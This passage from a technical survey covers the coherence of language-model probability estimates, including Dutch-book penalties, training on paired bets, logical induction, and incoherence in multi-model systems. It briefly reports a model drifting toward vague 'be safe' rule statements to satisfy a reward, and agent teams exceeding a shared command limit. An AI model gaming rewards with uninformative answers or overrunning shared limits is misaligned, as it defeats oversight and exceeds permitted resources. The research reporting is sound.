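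Sessions that are each coherent can also conflict with each other. Suppose one user asks for all 14 probabilities, and another asks the same questions after mentioning that they feel optimistic. Each list may fit a distribution, but if one gives the top bin 15% and the other 25%, no single distribution fits both. A model that works through related events privately has the same problem, because it may consider different events or settle on different numbers each time. Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster failed this way when it corrected each question using a different group of questions.

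### Penalties from representation theorems

The study tests a proposal from a paper Andrews first drafted in February 2026. In decision theory, a representation theorem states that behaviour satisfies certain conditions exactly when some well-defined objective could explain it. De Finetti's theorem covers credences and Afriat's covers purchases. Andrews proposes measuring how far a model's answers fall short of such conditions and using the result to evaluate or train the model.

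These measures detect any incoherence in the answers that a developer has collected. If the guaranteed profit is zero, a single probability distribution yields all of those answers. Tests of selected rules can miss incoherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) estimated probabilities from the internal activations of 12 models. For each pair of statements, it measured how far the model's probabilities for both statements, and for one given the other, were from a coherent set. The median distance was small, from 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject. But even a distance of zero for every pair would not show that one distribution fits all the statements.

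Testing beliefs and preferences separately can also miss a conflict between them. Andrews therefore includes a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015. It gives the exact conditions under which choices fit a single set of probabilities together with a utility function for money that does not favour risk.

For example, suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When both cost 50 cents, the agent buys three rain tickets and one dry ticket. Under the theorem's assumptions, it must consider rain at least as likely as dry weather. Later, with a larger budget, the agent buys 10 rain tickets at 40 cents each and 30 dry tickets at 60 cents each. Buying more of the more expensive ticket makes sense only if the agent considers dry weather at least one and a half times as likely as rain. The two purchases pass Afriat's test,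 because the agent could not have afforded the second bundle with its first budget of $2. But no single set of probabilities explains both purchases. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this test to language models.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit to reward a whole group of answers during training. This profit is exact, so it may give a less noisy signal than a reward model that has to learn what counts as coherent. However, it measures only the best Dutch book per unit of stake. If a model's answers about two unrelated stocks are equally incoherent, correcting the answers about one leaves the profit unchanged. Capping each stake separately, as De Bona and Finger do in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2015), avoids this because the profit then equals the sum of the corrections.

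### What the test leaves out

A perfect score applies only to the questions that were asked. In the two-stock experiment, a model could have passed the test on all 28 single-stock questions and still failed once the joint questions were included. The table shows how quickly the number of possible questions outgrows the number that Andrews and Sarkar asked about each stock-day. The last column excludes the impossible event and the certain one.

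| Days | Possible outcomes | Events in the test | All possible events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 52 | 65,534 |
| 3 | 64 | 122 | About $1.8\times10^{19}$ |
| 4 | 256 | 248 | About $10^{77}$ |

Only the one-day test covers every event. For longer periods, the conflicts the linear program can find depend on which questions are chosen. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new questions based on the results so far. This could find conflicts faster than a fixed list, but it would not prove that none remain. The questions should also give the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles may not need to agree.

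The linear program becomes too large as the period grows. It needs a constraint for every possible outcome, and $h$ days have $4^h$ outcomes. Ten days have about a million, which is manageable, but 20 days have about a trillion, as do two stocks over ten days. Adding outcomes only as needed, with the help of a MaxSAT solver, can avoid listing them all but may still take exponential time.

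## Training a model against bets on two statements

Searching for the best bet on a large set of answers can take too long to use in training. A developer can instead train a model against bets on small groups of answers and hope that larger groups become coherent too. The earlier examples prove that answers can pass every check on pairs and still conflict in threes, but only an experiment can show whether training produces such answers. Dragonevskiy ran one in 2026, training models on pairs of answers and then measuring relations among three.

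### A warning from contrast-consistent search

An earlier method shows how a rule about pairs can go wrong. A language model may repeat a common misconception even if its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, contain the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such answers without telling their program which ones were correct. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's activations for each text and returns the probability that the text is true. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the two probabilities. Training adjusts the probe, but not the language model, to minimise the average of

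$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term enforces the negation rule. A probe could satisfy it by assigning every statement a probability of 50%, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is near zero.

Across five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. In one test, Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question. This cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

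Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could return $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so the loss is zero. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ questions, and all of them give zero loss.

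Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof does not show that training will find a useless feature. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many probes predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes' answers matched her opinion rather than the review. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a method meant to remove such distracting features from the activations before the probe is trained.

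Adding more logical rules would help only in part. Burns and colleagues point out that negation alone doesn't determine which of the probe's two labels means "true", and that conjunctions could settle this. If two statements have opposite truth values, "both are true" must be false, so a probe that reverses every answer breaks the conjunction rule. But every possible world satisfies all the rules of logic, however many statements they cover, and only one of those worlds is real. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty with simulated characters, whose beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

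### Bettors limited to a few statements

The experiments build on Dragonevskiy's theorem about a bettor limited to $k$ statements at a time, whose guaranteed profit is

$$G_k(p)=\max_S\;\min_{q\in C_S}\;\max_{i\in S}|p_i-q_i|.$$

Here $S$ is a group of at most $k$ statements on which the bettor may bet, and $C_S$ is the set of coherent credences for that group. The bettor's profit is the largest distance, across all such groups, between the model's credences and the nearest coherent credences for that group.

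If the bettor may use every group of up to $k$ statements, a profit of zero is the same as $k$-local consistency. In the experiments, however, the bettor may use only groups that match a listed rule, such as negation or transitivity. A profit of zero therefore gives no information about groups that no rule covers. In the earlier example of the three senators, the bettor would miss the inconsistency unless the list included a rule for their differences.

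Dragonevskiy uses this theorem to predict that training against bets on $k$ statements should carry over to new examples of relations among $k$ or fewer statements, but not to relations among $k+1$. The theorem does not prove this prediction, because it doesn't determine which credences training will produce.

For example, suppose a model gives a 90% chance that Elbrus is higher than Mont Blanc, and a 90% chance that Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn. To be coherent, it must then give at least an 80% chance that Elbrus is higher than the Matterhorn. If it gives that claim 20% and its negation 80%, it passes every negation check, but a bettor can guarantee a profit of $(0.8-0.2)/3=0.2$ by combining bets on all three comparisons.

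### Where untrained models disagree with themselves

Besides negation, Dragonevskiy trained on pairs that ask the same question in two formats. A second theorem explains why ordinary training leaves a gap between the two answers. Suppose half the writers of the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of those who assert it write in English while 80% of those who deny it write in Russian. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim an 80% chance in English and a 20% chance in Russian. A bettor can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents in English and buy the same ticket back for 20 cents in Russian. The bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not the claim is true, or 30 cents per dollar of total stake. More text of the same kind would not help, since the predictions are already perfect.

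A user's choice of language is not evidence about whether a claim is true, so a model that answers questions should not change its credence because of it. Dragonevskiy accepts that treating language as evidence about who is writing is rational for predicting the training text.

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, having decided to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for all of them. All four medians were below that threshold, ranging from 0.000 to 0.024, but some errors were larger. Between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profits against it on mountain heights and river lengths were 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum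 of 0.5 for a bet on two statements. Dragonevskiy accepted that the original test had failed and set new criteria for the training experiments.

### Collapse and its cure

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from 2024. A control version learned only to judge simple facts. Another version learned the same facts with an added penalty for the profit on two kinds of bet:

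$$\tfrac12\,|c(P)+c(\text{not }P)-1|\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\,|c_1(P)-c_2(P)|,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the credences in the two formats. Each is the most a bettor can guarantee from that pair.

In the first experiment, which had four runs of each version, the median profit on negation was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But two of the four penalised runs did no better than chance on questions such as who is tallest, given that one person is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third. Some of the failed answers were all close to 50%, which satisfies both penalties. Others were confident and agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. Contrast-consistent search had a second term to prevent answers near 50%, and the "Banana" probes were an example of the other problem.

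For the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a calibration term, $(c(P)-t)^2$, for statements with a known answer, where $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Statements about invented things did not get this term, because 50% is a reasonable answer to them. The table compares each trained version, averaged over ten runs, with the original model.

| Measure | Untrained | Facts only | Facts, bets and calibration |
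|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity, not trained (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The bet penalty was weaker than in the first experiment, but four extra runs at the original strength also stayed accurate on average, so the weaker penalty was probably not the reason for the stability. The program was also changed to save the model every 200 steps and keep the version with the best mix of accuracy and coherence, which may have helped by discarding versions that had begun to collapse.

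A later comparison separated the effects of the bets and the calibration term. Calibration alone reduced the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the bets reduced it to 0.0015. Calibration alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so that improvement came from the bets.

### What happened to groups of three

Transitivity improved in all ten runs, although no bet in training involved three statements. This contradicts the prediction that training on pairs would not carry over to triples. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit carries over when the pairs and triples use the same words, so a model that learns to be consistent about "higher than" in pairs also becomes more consistent about it in triples.

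The size of the improvement should be interpreted cautiously, because the untrained model's average profit on transitivity was only 0.0036, which left little to correct. A model can also satisfy transitivity without knowing anything, since three answers of 50% always pass. And a model that becomes more accurate about heights will break the rule less often even if it has learned nothing about consistency.

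Training on facts alone made transitivity worse, raising the profit from 0.0036 to 0.020, and this accounts for much of the difference from the control. In the first experiment, which had no calibration term, training against bets kept the profit at 0.006, roughly the untrained model's level. The profit fell clearly below that level only when Dragonevskiy added calibration. The comparison that separated the betting term from the calibration term covers only negation and formats, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to transitivity.

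The other test on three statements used the conjunction rule. In the first experiment, the average profit was 0.070 for the untrained model and 0.069 after training with bets. Dragonevskiy counts this as no movement beyond noise, as predicted. But the control's profit rose to 0.118, so the bets may have prevented damage here too. The results table for the second experiment doesn't include conjunction.

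Training on pairs therefore had a small and uneven effect on triples. The experiments did not measure conflicts that appear only among five or ten statements. These conflicts can be smaller than the errors left after training. The earlier example with ten candidates allows a profit of only 1/90, while the error that remained between formats was 0.041.

### Larger models and new wording

At 7 billion parameters, the profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. In a small follow-up, halving the weight on the bets or raising the weight on calibration gave four stable runs out of four.

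The low profits from bets against the untrained 7-billion-parameter model may reflect the model's confidence rather than its knowledge. It answered nearly every question with near-certainty, even though some were about invented objects.

The effect also appeared in another model family. With Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), the average profit on negation fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and accuracy on facts was higher than in the control. Dragonevskiy then replaced the trained wording "it is not the case that" with "it is false that". The median profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the control's 0.126, so most of what the model had learned about negation did not depend on the exact phrase.

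A program can also correct answers without training, as ArbitrageForecaster does. Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on negation pairs but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of formats, because averaging a good answer with a bad one can produce a wrong one.

All these tests used sentences built from templates, so the related statements were always known. In ordinary text, the relations have to be found first. As a step towards this, Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed bets with a small network that chose where to bet. Its options were four real relations and four false ones, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated statement, and they were not labelled as real or false. The network learned to put 75% of its stake on the real ones, and the model trained against its bets became about as coherent as with the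 fixed bets. The network still chose from a short list of pairs, which is much easier than finding a conflict among many statements in free text.

### Training on logical rules

The differences between trained and untrained rules are larger in an experiment on true-or-false answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained Llama-2-7B on facts and rules from BeliefBank, so that it would not need a solver to repair its answers. Their penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, calculated as if the model's answers were independent. Suppose the model gives 90% to "an albatross is a bird" and 60% to "an albatross is an animal". The rule that birds are animals fails if the first is true and the second is false, which has probability $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, so the penalty is $-\log 0.64$.

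This penalty would work badly for forecasts. Credences of 60% in a statement and 40% in its negation are coherent, but two independent answers with those probabilities would contradict each other 48% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty. This keeps it from collapsing to 50%, but it also penalises honest doubt.

The table gives the share of rules that the model's own answers satisfied on new animals and plants. A reversed implication has the form "if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird".

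| Rules in training | Negation | Implication | Reversed implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| Negation | 48% | 14% | 68% |
| Implication | 1% | 99% | 52% |
| Both | 82% | 76% | 82% |

Training on implication alone made the model almost perfect on that rule but nearly always wrong on negation. It gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on negation alone made the model worse at implication. Training on both gave the best average and also made the model better at reversed implication, which follows logically from the other two rules.

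Calanzone and colleagues describe most of the transfer between rules as positive, since training on one rule often helped with others. But their averages combine results that varied widely with the wording of the answers. The model trained on negation satisfied that rule 92% of the time when it answered "true" or "false", 100% with "yes" or "no", 1% with "correct" or "incorrect", and 0% with "right" or "wrong".

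Calanzone and colleagues also tested longer arguments from EntailmentBank, in which each step draws a conclusion from several statements. The implication-trained model satisfied 98% of the steps in arguments of every length up to five levels, while the original model's score fell from 87% to 63% as the arguments got longer. This does not establish that training on pairs transfers to larger groups, because every statement in the collection is true and a step fails only if the model accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. A model that accepted everything would score 100%. They recommend training on the rules that matter for the intended use, or on all the available rules together if it is unclear which ones matter.

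### Matching explanations to behaviour

*Self-CTRL* trains on a different kind of pair, consisting of what a model says it does and what it does. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own name. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the chance of heads. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for stating chances that matched its own simulated tosses of 40 of the other 50 coins. The model was never trained to state the chance for the last ten coins, but the $R^2$ between its stated chances and its tosses of them rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true chances for the other 90 coins did about as well, at 0.62.

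A second experiment used rules about which requests the model would refuse. Another model used the stated rule to write requests that the first model would refuse. It succeeded 36% of the time before the first model was trained on the explanations and 92% of the time afterward. Consistency also improved for hate speech and vulnerable audiences, two categories of request that were absent from training.

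Here too, an uninformative answer could satisfy the reward. Without safeguards, the model often drifted towards saying only that it tries to "be safe", which is compatible with almost any behaviour. To counter this, the researchers asked for specific conditions in each rule, used several judges with different ethical views, and added rewards that discouraged needless refusals. The data also mattered, because Qwen3-8B complied with so many of the requests that there were few refusals to test a rule against.

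These gains were measured on new examples of the relation the model was trained on. *Self-CTRL* does not test whether the stated rules are consistent with one another, and it does not claim that the method makes a model consistent across all domains. It also expects the method to miss rare behaviour, because training rewards only agreement with behaviour that appears in the samples.

### A guarantee that holds only in the limit

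In one theory, defending against limited bettors does lead to global coherence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the bettor's computing time instead of the number of statements in a bet. It describes a market in mathematical statements. Each day, an algorithm sets a price for every statement, and a slow process proves more theorems. A trader is a program that chooses which statements to buy and sell, and whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

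A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the statement has a proof, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce a market that no trader can exploit. On day $n$, the algorithm combines the first $n$ traders from a list of all possible traders, capping each one's losses and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trades earn at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The combination can therefore never earn more than a dollar in total. If any single trader could exploit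 the market, the combination could too, so no trader can exploit it.

The prices of a logical inductor converge over time to globally coherent values. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, but the price of "A or B" stays five cents above the sum of the prices of A and B. Once the market has a proof that A and B exclude each other, a trader could sell "A or B", buy A and B, and make five cents every day indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to a conflict among any number of statements, because it takes only one trader to exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends the intuition to any pattern that an efficient method can find, since some trader can profit if the prices do not reflect it.

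None of this limits the incoherence on any particular day. A trader can win only a finite amount in a finite time, so prices can be badly incoherent for a million days without breaking the rule. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which the statement's price will stay close to one dollar. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible in general.

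A logical inductor learns some patterns long before it could prove each case, such as that late digits of $\pi$ are 7 about a tenth of the time. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Unlike a logical inductor, a language model trains for only a finite number of steps and against a short list of bettors.

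## Coherent components that form an incoherent system

Many applications divide a question among several model calls, and the resulting system can be incoherent even if each model is perfectly coherent. For example, a planning model may send each part of a problem to a different specialist and then assemble the answers. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Anany Kotawala, May 2026) studies systems of this kind.

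### Four prices that total 250%

In one test, a program asked four models about the largest US stock-market launch by an AI startup in 2026. Each model estimated the chance that the company would come from a different sector: infrastructure, model labs, applications, or anything else. Each saw only a yes-or-no question about its own sector. Their estimates were 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%.

Any single probability between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself. But exactly one of the four sectors must produce the largest launch, so the answers should add up to 1, and they add up to 2.50. (Such a set of outcomes, of which exactly one must happen, is a partition.) The nearest coherent answers come from subtracting the same amount from each:

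$$\frac{2.50-1}{4}=0.375.$$

This gives 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%. Kotawala measures incoherence by ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared corrections, which here is

$$\sqrt{4\times 0.375^2}=0.75.$$

The guaranteed profit equals the largest single correction, 0.375. A bettor who sells the system a quarter of a one-dollar ticket on each sector collects 62.5 cents and pays out 25 cents.

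Answers like these four cannot be well calibrated in general, although Kotawala describes each one as well calibrated. Only one sector in four wins, so calibrated answers would average 25%, but these average about 62%. The answers added up to more than 100% in 88 of the 100 partitions tested.

People make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, even though the physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. When medical students each judged either survival or death in hospital, the averages added up to 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people give too little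 weight to possibilities the question doesn't mention. A specialist model that is given one outcome of a partition is in a similar position.

### When coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole

Suppose a system has $k$ components, and each question belongs to one component, whose answer the system uses. Let $M_a$ be the set of coherent credences for component $a$'s questions taken alone, and let $M^*$ be the set of coherent credences for all the questions together. Kotawala's product-structure theorem states that coherent components always produce a coherent system exactly when

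$$M^*=M_1\times M_2\times\dots\times M_k.$$

The right-hand side contains every combination of coherent answers from the components. The condition therefore requires the joint constraints to rule out nothing that the components' own constraints allow.

The election example from the first section fails this condition. Suppose one component estimates the probability of a Democratic win and another estimates the probability of a Republican win. Each can give any number from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs fill a square, but the coherent pairs, which sum to at most 1, fill only a triangle inside it.

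The proof has two directions. If the two sets are equal, then any combination of coherent answers belongs to the right-hand side and therefore to $M^*$, so the system is coherent. If they differ, some list of answers belongs to the right-hand side but not to $M^*$. If each component gives its own part of that list, every part is coherent, but together they form the original list, which is incoherent.

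The condition amounts to logical independence, which means that every pattern of truth values possible for one component is compatible with every pattern possible for the others. If it holds, multiplying the components' distributions gives a joint distribution. If some patterns are incompatible, components that are certain of those patterns are each coherent but contradict one another. The earlier guarantee for overlaps without cycles doesn't apply here, because it assumes that groups agree on the claims they share, and separate components may not.

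The theorem applies to systems that pick one component's answer to each question. A system can avoid the problem by asking every component every question and averaging the answers. Suppose one model gives two exclusive and exhaustive outcomes 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. The averages, 55% and 45%, are coherent, because an average of coherent lists is always coherent. Taking the first outcome from one model and the second from the other gives 70% and 60%, which add up to 130%. But averaging over four models takes four times as many answers, and dividing the work among specialists is meant to avoid that extra work.

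### Mixing the answers of four models

The main experiment used 469 groups of questions, 402 from Paleka and colleagues' negation, conjunction and disjunction checks and 67 partitions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question eight times. A program averaged each model's answers to each question and moved the averages to the nearest coherent ones. It then assigned each question to a model at random and kept only that model's answer. Doing this four times for each group gave 1,876 assembled groups. Since each model's adjusted answers were coherent, any incoherence had to come from mixing answers from different models.

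| Relation | Incoherent groups |
|---|---|
| Partition | 94% |
| Negation | 66% |
| Disjunction | 43% |
| Conjunction | 33% |

Partitions and negations require an exact total, so almost any disagreement between models breaks the rule, but conjunctions and disjunctions allow a range of answers. The violation rate for negation is also higher when different models answer the two questions, because the overall rate includes the one case in four where random assignment gives both questions to the same model and no conflict can arise.

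These percentages count violations of any size, however small, so the average distance is more informative. It ranged from 0.058 for conjunctions to 0.118 for partitions. For a partition with $m$ outcomes, its size follows from how much the models disagree. If the assembled answers add up to $T$, their distance from coherence is $|T-1|/\sqrt m$, provided no correction pushes an answer below zero. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of the models' answers to question $j$. Because the program assigns each question independently, the variances add up, and the average squared distance is

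$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \sigma_j^2.$$

In the example where one model answers 70% and 30% and another answers 40% and 60%, each question has a variance of 0.0225, so the formula gives an average squared distance of 0.0225. Counting the cases gives the same average, because two of the four assignments are coherent and the other two, which total 130% and 70%, each have a squared distance of 0.045. In the experiment, the observed values for partitions and negations were within 7% of the formula's predictions.

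Differences between models explain only part of the problem. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the relation. Taking 32 samples per question instead of eight made almost no difference in a test with three of the models.

Stronger models reduced the size of the conflicts but not their frequency. When a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick answered the Polymarket partitions, the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the assembled groups were still incoherent.

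Random assignment is a simplification, since a real system would choose its specialists. In a small test of 20 partitions, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a model for each outcome and wrote its instructions. The average distance was 0.113, about half the 0.231 under random assignment, but all 20 partitions were still incoherent.

### Repair by projection

The repair replaces the assembled answers with the nearest coherent ones, an operation called projection. For a negation, it splits the error equally between the two answers. For a partition, as in the four-sector example, it subtracts the same amount from every answer unless this would make some answers negative.

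Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a simple method for the general case. It sorts the answers to find which ones should stay positive. For example, answers of 90%, 80% and 10% total 180%, which is 80 points too many. Subtracting the excess equally from all three would push the last answer below zero, so the method sets that answer to zero and subtracts 35 points from each of the others, leaving 55%, 45% and 0%.

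Conjunctions and disjunctions impose several inequalities, and correcting one can break another. The program therefore cycles through the constraints, keeping track of its earlier corrections, until the answers settle at the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. For the partitions, the repair took about a millisecond and needed no further model calls.

As in the earlier election example, moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones always improves the Brier score if the outcomes obey the stated relation. In the experiment, the score improved by 0.014 for negations, 0.008 for conjunctions and 0.005 for partitions. For disjunctions it got worse by 0.003, which could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the worse score to questions that the guarantee does not cover because their recorded outcomes broke the stated relation, for example when "P or Q" did not resolve as P and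 Q implied.

### The effect on betting losses

Kotawala also estimated what incoherence would cost a bettor who divides a stake among the statements in a group in proportion to the system's answers. The bettor's score is the logarithm of the share placed on the statement that came true. Over 1,770 groups with known outcomes, projection raised the score by an average of 0.115, which corresponds to about 12% more money per bet. The half of the groups closest to coherence gained nothing, and the quarter furthest from it gained 0.221.

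Most of the gain disappears if the bettor makes the prices coherent first. In the 1,252 groups in which exactly one statement came true, projection gained the proportional bettor 0.168, but gained only 0.006 for a bettor whose own method made the prices coherent. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from −0.003 to 0.017, so the true effect may be zero. The gain with the stronger models, tested only on partitions, was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

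The proportional bettor is not a clean test of incoherence either, because dividing a stake in proportion to the answers in a partition already makes the shares add up to 100%. The test therefore compares two ways of correcting the answers. For the four sectors, proportional division gives about 16%, 29%, 27% and 28%, while projection gives 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%. If the first sector won, the bettor would do far better without projection. Projection makes the smallest correction by subtracting the same amount from every answer, but this can nearly eliminate an outcome that a specialist considered quite likely.

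### Why asking the models to fix it was less reliable

Kotawala compared projection with three other fixes for partitions: giving each specialist web search results about its own outcome, telling each specialist about the whole partition, and having another model combine the answers.

| Method | Average distance | Distance above 0.05 | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.214 | 86% | – |
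| Web search | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Prompt about the partition | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Aggregating model | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
| Projection | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The search and prompt results cover only 30 partitions, for which the average distance without search was 0.260. The other rows cover 100.

Search increased the incoherence because each specialist still considered only one outcome. For a question about the world's population in mid-2027, every specialist found recent estimates of about 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each assigned a probability of around 70% to its own range. With search, the sum of their probabilities rose from about 125% to 222%.

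Prompting about the partition helped considerably on average, but not reliably. A larger test on 100 partitions measured the effects of two parts of the prompt separately. Listing all the outcomes reduced the average distance from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding that the probabilities must sum to 1 reduced it only slightly further, to 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. With the full prompt, 18 of the 100 partitions became less coherent, mostly political and economic ones for which the separate answers had already added up to roughly 100%.

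Even specialists that are given the rule and one another's answers can fail to coordinate. In another test on 20 partitions, each specialist saw all the outcomes, the requirement that their probabilities sum to 100%, and the answers the others had given in isolation. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no partition became fully coherent. One difficulty is that the specialists revise at the same time. If two answers total 120% and each specialist lowers its own by 20 points, the new total is 80%.

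Models did succeed when a planner could call the specialists repeatedly and then submit its own final answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, 3% to 5% of partitions remained noticeably incoherent, and with GPT-5.5 none did in 200 attempts. This approach took about five to seven times as many specialist calls as asking each question once.

The comparison also favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges. The projection program receives the exact constraint as an input, while the models have to infer it from text or apply it themselves.

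### The links must be known in advance

Projection can enforce only the relations that someone has stated. If the program isn't given the constraint that the four sectors exclude one another and cover every possibility, it treats each answer as a separate number between 0 and 1 and accepts a total of 250% as coherent. A planner that issues questions in a fixed format can record how they are related. When the relations are only implicit in a free-form exchange between models, a program has to recover them first, and Kotawala leaves this problem open. A classifier that compares questions in pairs, as in ConCoRD, could find only some of the relations.

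Projection can also be hard to compute for large sets of linked questions. It leaves coherent answers unchanged, so a program that could always compute it could also be used to test coherence, which is NP-hard in general. The partitions in the main experiment had at most eight outcomes each.

Similar failures occur when components share resources or data. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested teams of three agents with a shared limit of 20 commands. All five teams exceeded the limit. Four out of five still did so when the agents could see a running total, but none did when the surrounding program refused the 21st command. Fixed quotas for each agent would also work, because agents that stayed within quotas adding up to 20 could not exceed the shared limit. This turns the shared limit into separate limits, as the product-structure theorem requires, but an agent cannot then use another's unused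 share. Quotas would work badly for forecasts, because capping the probability of each of four answers at 25% would rule out any confident prediction.

Heng also examined 45 public networks of links between databases that describe the same things under different names. In 23 of them, a chain of "same as" links joined two entries that a single database lists as distinct. Checking one pair of databases at a time could not find these errors. When agents with partial views merged such data, they created hidden conflicts of this kind in nine of 40 tasks. A check on the whole network removed all nine.

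## How far a sample of local checks can be trusted

A developer who can't test all of a model's answers together can still test a random sample of small groups of answers, which gives a reliable estimate of how often such groups fail. How densely the questions are connected determines whether a low failure rate also means that the answers nearly fit one distribution or ranking.

### Counting the groups

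A thousand statements form far too many groups to check, but most groups don't need checking because their statements are logically unrelated. The table shows how the number of groups to check falls if the statements divide into 100 unrelated topics of ten statements each.

| Group size | All groups | Groups within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 21,000 |

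A program could then skip the groups and test each topic as a whole. But the topics are hard to find. A search for related pairs would miss the three statements about which senators vote differently, because no two of them constrain each other. Real topics also overlap. Interest rates, for example, affect both elections and house prices, so a chain of relations may connect nearly all the statements.

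A failure rate also depends on which pairs are counted. Suppose each of the thousand statements is logically related to ten others, which makes 5,000 related pairs. If 0.1% of all 499,500 pairs fail, that is about 500 pairs, or 10% of the related pairs, which are the only ones that can fail.

### Average failures and chosen failures

A user who asks about two random statements will rarely meet one of those 500 bad pairs. But 45 statements form 990 pairs, so if the bad pairs are scattered at random, a user who relies on 45 statements at once has about a 63% chance of relying on at least one bad pair. The bad pairs may also be concentrated in one topic. A topic with 32 statements has 496 pairs, and a model could contradict itself on every one of them and still have an overall failure rate of 0.1%.

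A bettor can look for the bad pairs and bet only on those. The guaranteed profit measures this worst case, so it can be high even when the average is low. For the largest untrained model that Dragonevskiy tested, the average profit between formats was only 0.064, but 13.3% of the statements allowed a profit above 0.25, and these account for more than half of the average.

### What a random sample guarantees

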